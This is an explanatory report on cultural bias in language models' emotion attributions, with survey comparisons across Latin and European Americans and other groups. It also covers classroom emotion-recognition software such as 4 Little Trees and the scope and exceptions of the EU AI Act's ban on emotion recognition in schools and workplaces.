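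Some errors reversed the pattern in the survey answers. After their own success in an exam, people in both groups, especially European Americans, expressed pride and self-esteem more than closeness and friendliness. When Gemini and Qwen answered as European Americans, their answers put closeness and friendliness ahead of pride and self-esteem.

### Too little variety

The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Bhattacharyya and colleagues calculated how many points of the six-point scale each group effectively used, as e raised to the power of −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers at each point. A model that answers "4" half the time and "5" the other half scores 2, and one that answers "4" 90% of the time and "5" the rest scores about 1.4. European Americans averaged 4.94, and the models playing them averaged 2.79. Mexicans and Chileans averaged 5.26, and the models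 playing them averaged about 3.3 and 3.2.

When a European American had done badly on a test, each model gave every pleasant social emotion the same rating in all 190 runs.

The study's design accounts for some of this uniformity. The 198 Americans in the survey had different ages, families and temperaments, whereas the model received the same short description 190 times. Asking one person the same question 190 times would also produce little variety. A fairer test would give each run a different biography. But researchers who use a model as a cheap substitute for survey participants, with only a nationality in the prompt, will make a country look far more uniform than it is.

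Bhattacharyya and colleagues also raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. This changed little for most models. Qwen's answers became much more varied but matched the survey less well.

### Latin Americans in English

When the researchers asked the Mexican and Chilean questions in English, every model matched the survey better overall. Five models portrayed Latin Americans as more expressive than European Americans, up from two in Spanish. Four gave Latin Americans the wider gap between closeness and pride, which none had done in Spanish.

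Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that the models learned more about Latin American culture from English text than from Spanish. Alternatively, the models may use rating scales differently in Spanish. In the original test, nationality and language changed together, so if the models tend to give lower ratings in Spanish, they would have appeared to portray Latin Americans as reserved. The Spanish questions also used *vergüenza*, which covers embarrassment as well as shame, where the English ones used "ashamed".

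The questions about European Americans were in English from the start, so switching to English could not have corrected the main error, and a failure to understand Spanish cannot explain it.

### Do models reproduce Western norms?

Researchers often attribute cultural errors to models applying Western norms to everyone. *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2023), an influential source for this view, compared English with Spanish, Chinese and Japanese.

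They first examined how language models represent 271 emotion words. In models trained separately on English and Japanese, the distances between emotion words were almost uncorrelated (0.06). In a single model trained on many languages, the correlation was 0.49, as if the Japanese words had moved towards the English pattern. Spanish and Chinese showed the same change. Some of the increase may be because the separate models also had different training text, and any two models trained separately will differ somewhat.

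*Cultural affordances and emotional experience* (Kitayama, Mesquita and Karasawa, 2006) found that Japanese participants reported engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, while North Americans tended towards the reverse. A model that reflected this difference might rate pride as more likely for an American receiving an award in front of co-workers, and embarrassment as more likely for a Japanese person. Havaldar and colleagues tested this for pride and shame by measuring the probability GPT-3 assigned to sentences such as "I feel proud" after six such situations, in English and Japanese. They found no consistent pattern, which suggests that GPT-3 did not reflect the cultural difference. However, a model that applied American norms in both languages should have favoured pride in both.

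Finally, they put 19 questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Eight volunteers, two for each language, rated how well the answers suited a native speaker. The English answers scored highest. Answers for China and Japan scored lower, especially when the questions were in Chinese or Japanese. In the main example, they asked GPT-4 in English how someone living in Japan would feel about confronting a friend at the friend's home. It answered "nervous and anxious". When asked in Japanese, it predicted a fun and exciting experience.

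The volunteers judged only whether each answer suited their own culture, so a low rating shows that an answer seemed wrong for Japan, but not that it would have seemed right to Americans. The ratings therefore do not establish Havaldar and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4 answers in Japanese like an American who speaks the language but does not know the culture. Few Americans would enjoy confronting a friend at home, so an answer that describes enjoying it is not typically American. GPT-4 may have processed the question as one about a game, because the Japanese word used, *taiketsu*, can also mean a contest.

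*Analyzing Cultural Representations of Emotions in LLMs through Mixed Emotion Survey* (Dudy, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) compared models more directly with people. It used findings on how Japanese and Americans differ in mixed emotions, the pleasant and unpleasant feelings that a situation produces together. The models again did not fully match the human pattern.

The survey of Latin and European Americans tests the Western explanation more strictly because it includes Western answers. If the models had applied European American norms to everyone, they should have matched European Americans best and portrayed Latin Americans as too proud and angry. Instead, they portrayed European Americans as too friendly, and five of the six portrayed them as expressing engaging emotions more strongly than Latin Americans. Models may still be biased towards Western values or be more accurate about Western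 customs, but for these emotions they did not reproduce what Westerners reported.

Arabs, like Westerners, report experiencing disengaging emotions more than engaging ones, according to Kitayama and colleagues. They argue that pride and strength help Arabs protect family and tribe, whereas Westerners use them to assert an independent self. This is a broad claim about many countries, and it does not fit easily with the deference that *hasham* demands among the Awlad 'Ali. If it is right, models that portray everyone as friendly would misread Arabs in the same way they misread European Americans, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues did not test an Arab persona.

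### Why the models might favour friendliness

Developers train chat models to give answers that people rate highly, and people tend to like warmth and agreement. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that this could make models exaggerate friendliness and closeness. It would also help explain why models from different companies resemble one another. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.72 with other models' ratings but only 0.47 with people's. Researchers could test this conjecture by giving the survey to the same model before and after this training.

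In CEDAR, Claude chose anger far more often than people did, which would not be expected if training for agreeable answers always suppressed disengaging emotions. However, CEDAR tested different models and asked what people would feel rather than what they would show their friends.

The wording of the prompt could also have affected the results, because it described the American as white, European American or Caucasian, but the Mexican and the Chilean only by nationality. Developers train models to be careful about race, so a model might avoid describing a white person as proud or angry. Nobody has tested this either, though it would only require repeating the survey with "American" in place of "white American".

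Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested whether the rating scale had caused the results. They asked the models, in English, to choose between one engaging and one disengaging emotion. The table shows how often each model chose the engaging one.

| Model | Playing Latin Americans | Playing European Americans |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model | 60.7% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.7% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 69.6% | 54.4% |
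| Phi 4 | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.0% | 57.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 96.7% | 69.0% |

Only Gemini chose disengaging emotions more often than engaging ones when answering for European Americans. Bhattacharyya and colleagues take the other five models' results as a sign that the error is deeply encoded. But five of the six models chose engaging emotions less often for European Americans than for Latin Americans, matching the direction of the human difference. Their answers seem to reflect how the two groups differ, while leaning towards engaging emotions for both. A general tendency towards friendliness, whatever its cause, fits these results better than a lack of information about European Americans.

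### The person who feels and the person who interprets

In the survey, each model played one person describing their own reactions. *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* instead separates the person who feels the emotion from the person who interprets it. It uses a collection from the 1990s in which students described events that had made them feel joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame or guilt. The reference label is the emotion the writer reported feeling. Six models read 5,250 of these descriptions in English, 350 from each of 15 countries, and named the emotion while playing a person from each country in turn.

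GPT-4o's average accuracy varied little with the interpreter's nationality, staying between 72% and 75% for all 15 personas. It varied much more with the writer's country, from 62% for events from China to 80% for those from Austria and Malawi. Accuracy was not consistently higher for Western writers. GPT-4o scored 73% on American events and 69% on Swedish ones, below its scores for Honduras (79%) and India (78%).

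The low score for China could come from cultural differences, from the English translations or from how much detail the students gave. Some descriptions would be ambiguous in any culture. One mentions only a serious argument with a dear person, which could involve anger, sadness or guilt.

Every model had difficulty identifying shame and guilt. The models often confused the two and frequently labelled shame as sadness. F1 scores for shame and guilt rarely exceeded 0.65, compared with more than 0.93 for joy. The models also confused shame and guilt in stories from Western countries, so unfamiliar cultures cannot explain all of these errors.

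The scoring also limits what the test can show about interpreters. Suppose an American writes about guilt, but most Chinese readers would think the story was about shame. A model that played a Chinese reader accurately would answer "shame" and be marked wrong, because the only correct answer is what the writer felt. To test whether a model can predict how Chinese readers interpret Americans, researchers would need Chinese readers to label the American stories.

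## Emotion monitoring in classrooms and the European Union's ban

Language models often labelled students' stories of shame as "sadness", but the students had written them decades earlier and nobody acted on the labels. When software monitors pupils' emotions during a lesson, a teacher receives the results and may treat a child differently because of them. Since February 2025 the European Union has prohibited most such monitoring in its schools, partly because people in different cultures express emotions differently. The ban does not cover software that analyses a pupil's typed Arabic or names the emotion in a storybook picture.

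### What 4 Little Trees measured

4 Little Trees is a learning platform from the Hong Kong company Find Solution AI. CNN (2021) described how pupils studying at home during the pandemic used it for tests and homework as part of the school curriculum. Through the camera on their computer or tablet, the software measured points on their facial muscles and identified emotions including happiness, sadness, anger, surprise and fear. It also recorded their marks and how long they took to answer. It then produced reports on each pupil's strengths, weaknesses and motivation, forecast their grades and adapted the exercises.

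The number of Hong Kong schools using the platform had grown from 34 to 83 in a year. The platform's founder, Viola Lam, a former teacher, had sometimes learned that pupils were struggling only when their exam results arrived, and she wanted teachers to be able to help sooner. Ka Tim Chu, a vice principal who used the platform, said it saved time on setting and marking work. It could also monitor every face in a large class, which a teacher can't.

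The five emotions CNN names are all on Ekman's list, but a pupil doing algebra is more likely to be confused, bored or absorbed. The software, or the teacher reading its report, has to infer motivation from a label such as "sadness", and that inference can be wrong even when the label is right. Pascale Fung, an AI researcher at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, told CNN that good software could identify primary emotions up to 90% of the time. Fung hoped for 60% or 70% for irritation, enthusiasm or anxiety, which a teacher would probably find more useful.

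Lam put the platform's accuracy in Hong Kong at 85%. She trained it on faces that matched the pupils' demographics and expected ethnically mixed communities to be harder for it. Matching the faces was sensible, but the 85% figure comes from a mostly Chinese city and can't be assumed to hold in a Marseille school where a third of the pupils speak Arabic at home.

### Engaged pupils who look unhappy

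Some classroom errors would occur in any country. In *Mapping Bias*, Vedantham, Chouti and colleagues (2025) examined DAiSEE, a collection of students' faces that developers use to train software to detect engagement in online lessons. They had two existing programs estimate valence and arousal, on scales from −1 to 1, for 100 images labelled "engagement" and 100 labelled "boredom".

| Label in the dataset | Valence (HSEmotion) | Valence (EmoNet) | Arousal (HSEmotion) | Arousal (EmoNet) |
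|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | −0.015 | −0.415 | 0.270 | 0.375 |
| Boredom | 0.077 | 0.007 | 0.143 | 0.013 |

Both programs rated the engaged faces as less pleasant than the bored ones. Vedantham and colleagues had expected engagement to look pleasant, and they conclude that many of the labels are wrong. They may be right, but people also scowl when they concentrate, so the expectation could be wrong instead. The two programs' ratings of how unpleasant the engaged faces look also differ considerably, which is a reason not to rely on either number. If concentration does look unpleasant, a school that treats unhappy-looking faces as a warning sign will get alerts about some of its hardest-working pupils.

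### Whether the camera helps pupils learn

Lam told CNN that pupils who learned with 4 Little Trees did 10% better in exams. This is the founder's own figure, not the result of a published trial. Even if it is accurate, the emotion readings may not have caused the improvement, because the platform also identified gaps in pupils' knowledge and gave them matching exercises, some of them games.

A trial could separate these effects by randomly assigning pupils to ordinary homework, the platform with the camera off, or the platform with the camera on. If the two platform groups improved equally, the school could keep the exercises and stop using the camera.

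The better argument for the camera is that it might help teachers notice distress. In an online class of 35, a teacher may not notice a child who is miserable at home and says nothing, and an alert might prompt the teacher to ask. That would be worth having even if exam results didn't change, provided the alerts picked out children who were actually distressed.

### How a wrong label becomes unfair

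Suppose a pupil comes from a family in which children sit still and lower their eyes in front of adults, much as the Awlad 'Ali do to show *hasham*. The pupil is calm, but the software labels the lowered face "sadness", and the weekly report describes low motivation. The teacher responds by setting easier exercises. With less practice on harder material, the pupil does worse in the next exam, which seems to confirm the report.

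How unfair this is to a group depends on how often it happens to that group. In an invented example, a school has two groups of pupils, A and B, each with 100 who are calm and 10 who are upset. The developers trained the software mainly on faces like those in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Calm pupils whom the software flags as upset | 5 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Upset pupils whom it flags as upset | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
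| Alerts that are correct | 8 of 13 (62%) | 8 of 28 (29%) |
| Accuracy | 94% | 80% |

Accuracy for the whole school is 87%, slightly better than Lam's figure for Hong Kong, and a vendor could truthfully quote it. But neither that figure nor the recall for upset pupils, which is 80% in both groups, shows that calm pupils in group B are four times as likely to get a false alert.

The false alerts also take help away from pupils who are upset. If the school's counsellor has time to see 20 of the 41 pupils with alerts and picks them at random, about 12 will be calm, and about ten of those will come from group B. The counsellor will see only about eight of the school's 20 upset pupils. A teacher may eventually notice that alerts about group B are usually wrong and start to ignore them. The eight upset pupils the software correctly identified in that group would then get no help.

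Repeated monitoring makes this worse. If errors were independent from day to day, a calm pupil in group B would have a 67% chance of at least one false alert in a five-day week (1 − 0.8⁵), compared with 23% in group A. But a camera that misreads a child's usual expression on Monday will probably misread it again on Tuesday. The same 20 pupils might then get an alert every day, and five alerts in a week would look like strong evidence to a teacher.

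The school could set a stricter alert threshold for group B. Suppose this cuts the false alerts there from 20 to 5 but also reduces the number of upset pupils found from 8 to 4. Calm pupils in both groups would then be equally likely to trigger false alerts, but upset pupils in group B would be half as likely to be noticed as those in group A. Changing the threshold replaces one kind of unfairness with another. To reduce both, the developers would have to make the software better at telling calm from upset faces in group B. A separate threshold would also require data on which group each child belongs to.

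The experiments with Arabic speakers found many mismatched labels, but no experiment traced a label to a decision about a pupil, an employee or a patient. The results give reason to expect harm to Arabic speakers if schools relied on such labels, but they can't show that such harm has happened or how often.

### Software that labels a story

A model that names the emotions in a storybook labels drawings rather than children, so its mistakes harm pupils in a different way. Suppose a reading app asks pupils how a character feels and takes its answer key from a model. If the model has labelled a calm character *ghadab* (anger), as most of the model runs in the storybook example would have done, a pupil who answers "calm" loses a mark. A native speaker may dismiss the error, but a child who is learning Arabic as a second language, or an autistic child who uses the app to learn what expressions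 mean, has less reason to doubt the answer key and may learn the wrong word.

An error in the answer key is much easier to catch than a system's misreading of a pupil's mood. The teacher, the parents and the other children can all see the page, and the publisher can correct the key for everyone. Only the pupil knows whether a report about their mood is wrong, and they may never see the report.

Publishers can also have local readers check the labels before any child uses the app, but one reader may not be enough. Pilotti, Alabdulrahman and colleagues showed college students in Saudi Arabia drawings of a person who looked angry, happy or sad, surrounded by people who showed another emotion or none. In earlier studies, people from collectivist societies had taken the surrounding faces into account, but the Saudi students did so only when they rated happiness. Students with more collectivist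 views also rated the central person as happier, regardless of the surrounding faces. Two readers from the same Saudi campus may therefore disagree about how happy a character is.

### What the European Union prohibits

The European Union's 2024 AI Act bans a few uses of AI and regulates others according to their risk. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to companies that sell these systems and to schools that use them.

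The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it took effect only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, and people affected can complain to a national authority, according to Eduverse's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

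The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left its wording on emotions unchanged. It added prohibitions on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. These prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which affects emotion recognition outside schools and workplaces.

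Lawmakers explained the ban in a recital, or introductory paragraph, which is reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 44* page. It refers to "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition, mainly because the expression of emotions varies considerably across cultures and situations, and even within one person. The lawmakers add that such systems are unreliable, not specific enough and hard to generalise, and the research on faces supports these criticisms.

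Their other reason is the imbalance of power. Pupils and employees can't easily refuse a camera or dispute its results. Some commentators worry that the ban would lose its justification if the software's technical faults were fixed. The Polish lawyer Kupiec, in *Teaching without emotions*, replies that the ban rests mainly on the imbalance of power, so even perfectly accurate software should stay out of schools.

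Kupiec is probably right about the ban's purpose, but neither the scientific concern nor the concern about power explains its limits by itself. The scientific concern can't be why the ban stops at schools and workplaces, because emotional expression varies between cultures as much in a shop as in a classroom. Power also can't be why the ban leaves out written text, since a teacher has as much power over a pupil who writes as over one in front of a camera. The ban covers cases where both concerns apply, which leaves out a good deal of software.

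### Faces, keystrokes and typed Arabic

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. These are personal data that software extracts from someone's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as the face, the voice or the way they walk. Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data, but in guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission argues that the ban should have the same scope as the Act's other rules on emotion recognition, and so cover only inferences from biometric data. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which could read the article more broadly.

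The table applies the Commission's reasoning to a school. Most of the cases are close to examples in its guidelines, and the storybook case extends those examples.

| What the software does | Does the ban cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Infers from pupils' faces whether they are interested | Yes | It infers an emotional state from biometric data |
| Counts how often a pupil smiles | No | A smile is a visible expression, and the software draws no conclusion from it |
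| Infers frustration from the rhythm of a pupil's typing | Yes | Keystroke patterns are biometric data |
| Infers sadness from the words a pupil types in Arabic | No | The content of a text is not biometric data |
| Names the emotion of a drawn character | No | The character is not a person and has no biometric data |
| Infers emotions in a language app that a learner has chosen privately | No | No educational institution is involved |
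| Infers emotions in the same app when a school requires it | Yes | The school has brought it into education |

A European school could not lawfully use 4 Little Trees as CNN described it. The ban applies to online learning as well as classrooms, and the Commission specifically rules out measuring students' motivation in this way. Lam said the platform stored measurements of facial muscles instead of video. This protects privacy to some extent, but under the Commission's interpretation the measurements are still biometric data. The company could remove the camera function and keep the marks, the timing and the adapted exercises.

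Typed Arabic is a larger gap in the ban. A school might scan pupils' messages for signs of distress, using software that first translates them into English. If a pupil asked God to have mercy on the family's dead and cure its sick, the software could classify the prayer as negative, as most English speakers did with a similar post, and report the pupil to a counsellor. Article 5(1)(f) would not apply, even though the error would be plainly cultural and the school would have the same power over its pupils as any other.

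Other rules might still apply. The software would process personal data, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, would require the school to treat pupils fairly and keep accurate data about them. Kupiec thinks that emotion recognition from faces or voices would struggle to meet the accuracy requirement even where the AI Act permits it, because nobody can check what a person feels. The same problem applies to emotion labels inferred from a message.

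### When one word makes the difference

Even for faces, the ban can depend on the word the software returns. The Act treats fatigue and pain as physical states, not emotions. A program that labels a pupil with drooping eyelids "bored" is therefore prohibited, but one that labels the same pupil "tired" may not be. The Commission has ruled out one such relabelling by stating that an "angry attitude" counts as an emotion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that people can mistake expressions of tiredness and pain for emotions, and that these physical states will be hard to distinguish from emotions using biometric data alone.

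Exams raise a similar problem. A school may track pupils' eyes to see whether they look at unauthorised material, but not to detect whether they are anxious. Software that reports an intention to cheat is harder to classify, because the article prohibits inferring "emotions", while the Act's definition of emotion recognition also includes intentions. Kupiec and the Dutch data protection authority think the ban covers both, and the Commission's guidelines tend to support this reading, but the Future of Privacy Forum considers the question open. These distinctions matter for a pupil who looks down out of respect when an examiner walks past, because software could report this as looking at unauthorised material, anxiety or an intention to cheat.

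The Future of Privacy Forum also finds it unclear whether the ban applies to a product that can detect emotions but has another main purpose, such as a program that transcribes meetings. It notes a conflict over the term "biometric data". The GDPR uses the term only for data that can identify a particular person, and a recital in the AI Act calls for reading the two laws together. The Commission nevertheless applies the AI Act's broader definition to the ban. If a court preferred the narrower definition, the ban might not cover software that measured expressions but couldn't tell one child from another.

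### Medical and safety exceptions

The Commission wants authorities to interpret both exceptions narrowly. A school may use emotion recognition to assist autistic pupils or make lessons more accessible to blind or deaf pupils. A product used for therapy must carry the CE mark that European law requires of medical devices. Checking a class's general well-being or looking for burnout or depression does not count as medical use.

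Safety means protecting life or health, so preventing theft does not qualify. For example, an employer could monitor whether someone who works with dangerous chemicals is concentrating, but could not use the results to judge that person's performance. Under either exception, a school or employer has to show that it has an explicit need and that no less intrusive method would work.

The exceptions depend on what the software is for, and software with a permitted purpose can still be inaccurate. A device that tells an autistic pupil how classmates feel is lawful if it meets the conditions, but it could label a respectful Arab classmate "afraid", and the pupil relying on it may be the one least able to notice the mistake.

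### Employees, callers and migrants

The ban applies to workplaces much as it does to schools. It covers job applicants as well as employees, so an employer can't use emotion recognition in interviews. A call centre can't use it to track anger in its staff, but it can track anger in customers, for instance to help staff deal with angry callers.

An Arabic-speaking customer is therefore less protected than the person who answers the phone. In Chronaki's experiment, English speakers did worst with Arabic voices. If English speakers labelled the recordings used to train the company's software, the software might mark Arabic-speaking callers as angry more often than it should.

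Data protection law gives customers some protection. In a 2022 case described by the Future of Privacy Forum, before the AI Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to detect emotions in recordings of customers' and employees' voices. It ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions.

The AI Act classes emotion recognition outside work and education as high-risk, so it is legal, but its makers must meet requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the July amendment delayed them to December 2027. Until then, the Act mainly protects callers by requiring organisations to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them. The European Commission explains that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

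Several organisations and individuals asked the Commission to extend the ban to sensitive settings such as migration, where many of the people affected speak Arabic. In its report of May 2026, the Commission saw no immediate need to do so. It said it lacked evidence that classifying these systems as high-risk was not enough to protect people's rights, and promised to consider the matter further. This reasoning is weak because the high-risk rules had not yet started to apply, so they could not have produced evidence either way.

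### Banning the software or testing it by group

Lawmakers could let schools use emotion recognition that has passed a test for each group of pupils, instead of banning it. In the invented school, they might require the false alert rates for groups A and B to differ by no more than a few percentage points. Developers would then have a reason to improve the software for group B, and children in distress would keep whatever benefit the alerts bring.

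Supporters of testing can also point out that teachers misread faces. Fung told CNN that "human beings are not good at reading facial expressions", and a teacher who mistakes lowered eyes for sulking makes the same error as the software. A fair test would compare the software with actual teachers, but no figures from Hong Kong do this. However, a teacher can ask the pupil what is wrong and sometimes learn from the answer. Software shared by 83 schools repeats its mistake in all of them.

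The amended Act makes such tests easier for high-risk systems. A company has to know who belongs to which ethnic group to find out whether its software treats the groups differently, but European law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin. A new Article 4a lets companies use this data to detect and correct bias when other data would not be enough. They have to protect it, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

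A test for each group would still face practical problems in a school:

- **Numbers.** If the true rate of false alerts is 20%, a school with ten calm pupils in a group has an 11% chance of seeing none at all (0.8¹⁰). Even with 100 calm pupils, the margin of error is about eight points in either direction. Only a developer with results from many schools could do this properly.
- **Groups.** A developer who pooled every Arabic-speaking pupil in Europe would combine Moroccan, Syrian and Iraqi families, and a good average could hide a poor result for one of them.
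- **Reference labels.** Someone has to decide which pupils are really calm. Teachers may misread the same faces as the software, and pupils may not want to admit to a school that they are upset.

The reference labels are the hardest of these to fix. If the software made the same mistakes as the teachers, it could get an excellent score on the group that teachers misread most. Asking the pupils privately would be better, though a child who hides distress from the teacher may also hide it on a questionnaire.

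Kupiec's objection would also remain if the software were equally accurate for all pupils. A school whose software read every pupil perfectly would know which teachers bored which children, and the children could do nothing about it. For classroom cameras, a ban therefore seems the better choice at present. The evidence that they help learning is a company's own figure, and the tests that might justify them need reference labels that schools can't easily obtain.

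A storybook publisher can ask Arabic readers about every page, compare readers from Morocco with readers from Oman, and correct the labels without monitoring any child. It could add *hasham* or a plain "calm" to the answer key wherever readers want it. The AI Act's ban doesn't require any of this, so publishers and the schools that buy from them will decide whether it happens.

The ban in Article 5(1)(f) applies to products sold or used in the European Union, so it protects Arabic-speaking pupils who go to school there but not those in Riyadh or Dubai, where schools are subject to their own countries' laws. A European company could apparently still sell a Gulf school a classroom camera system that it could not sell to a school in Berlin.
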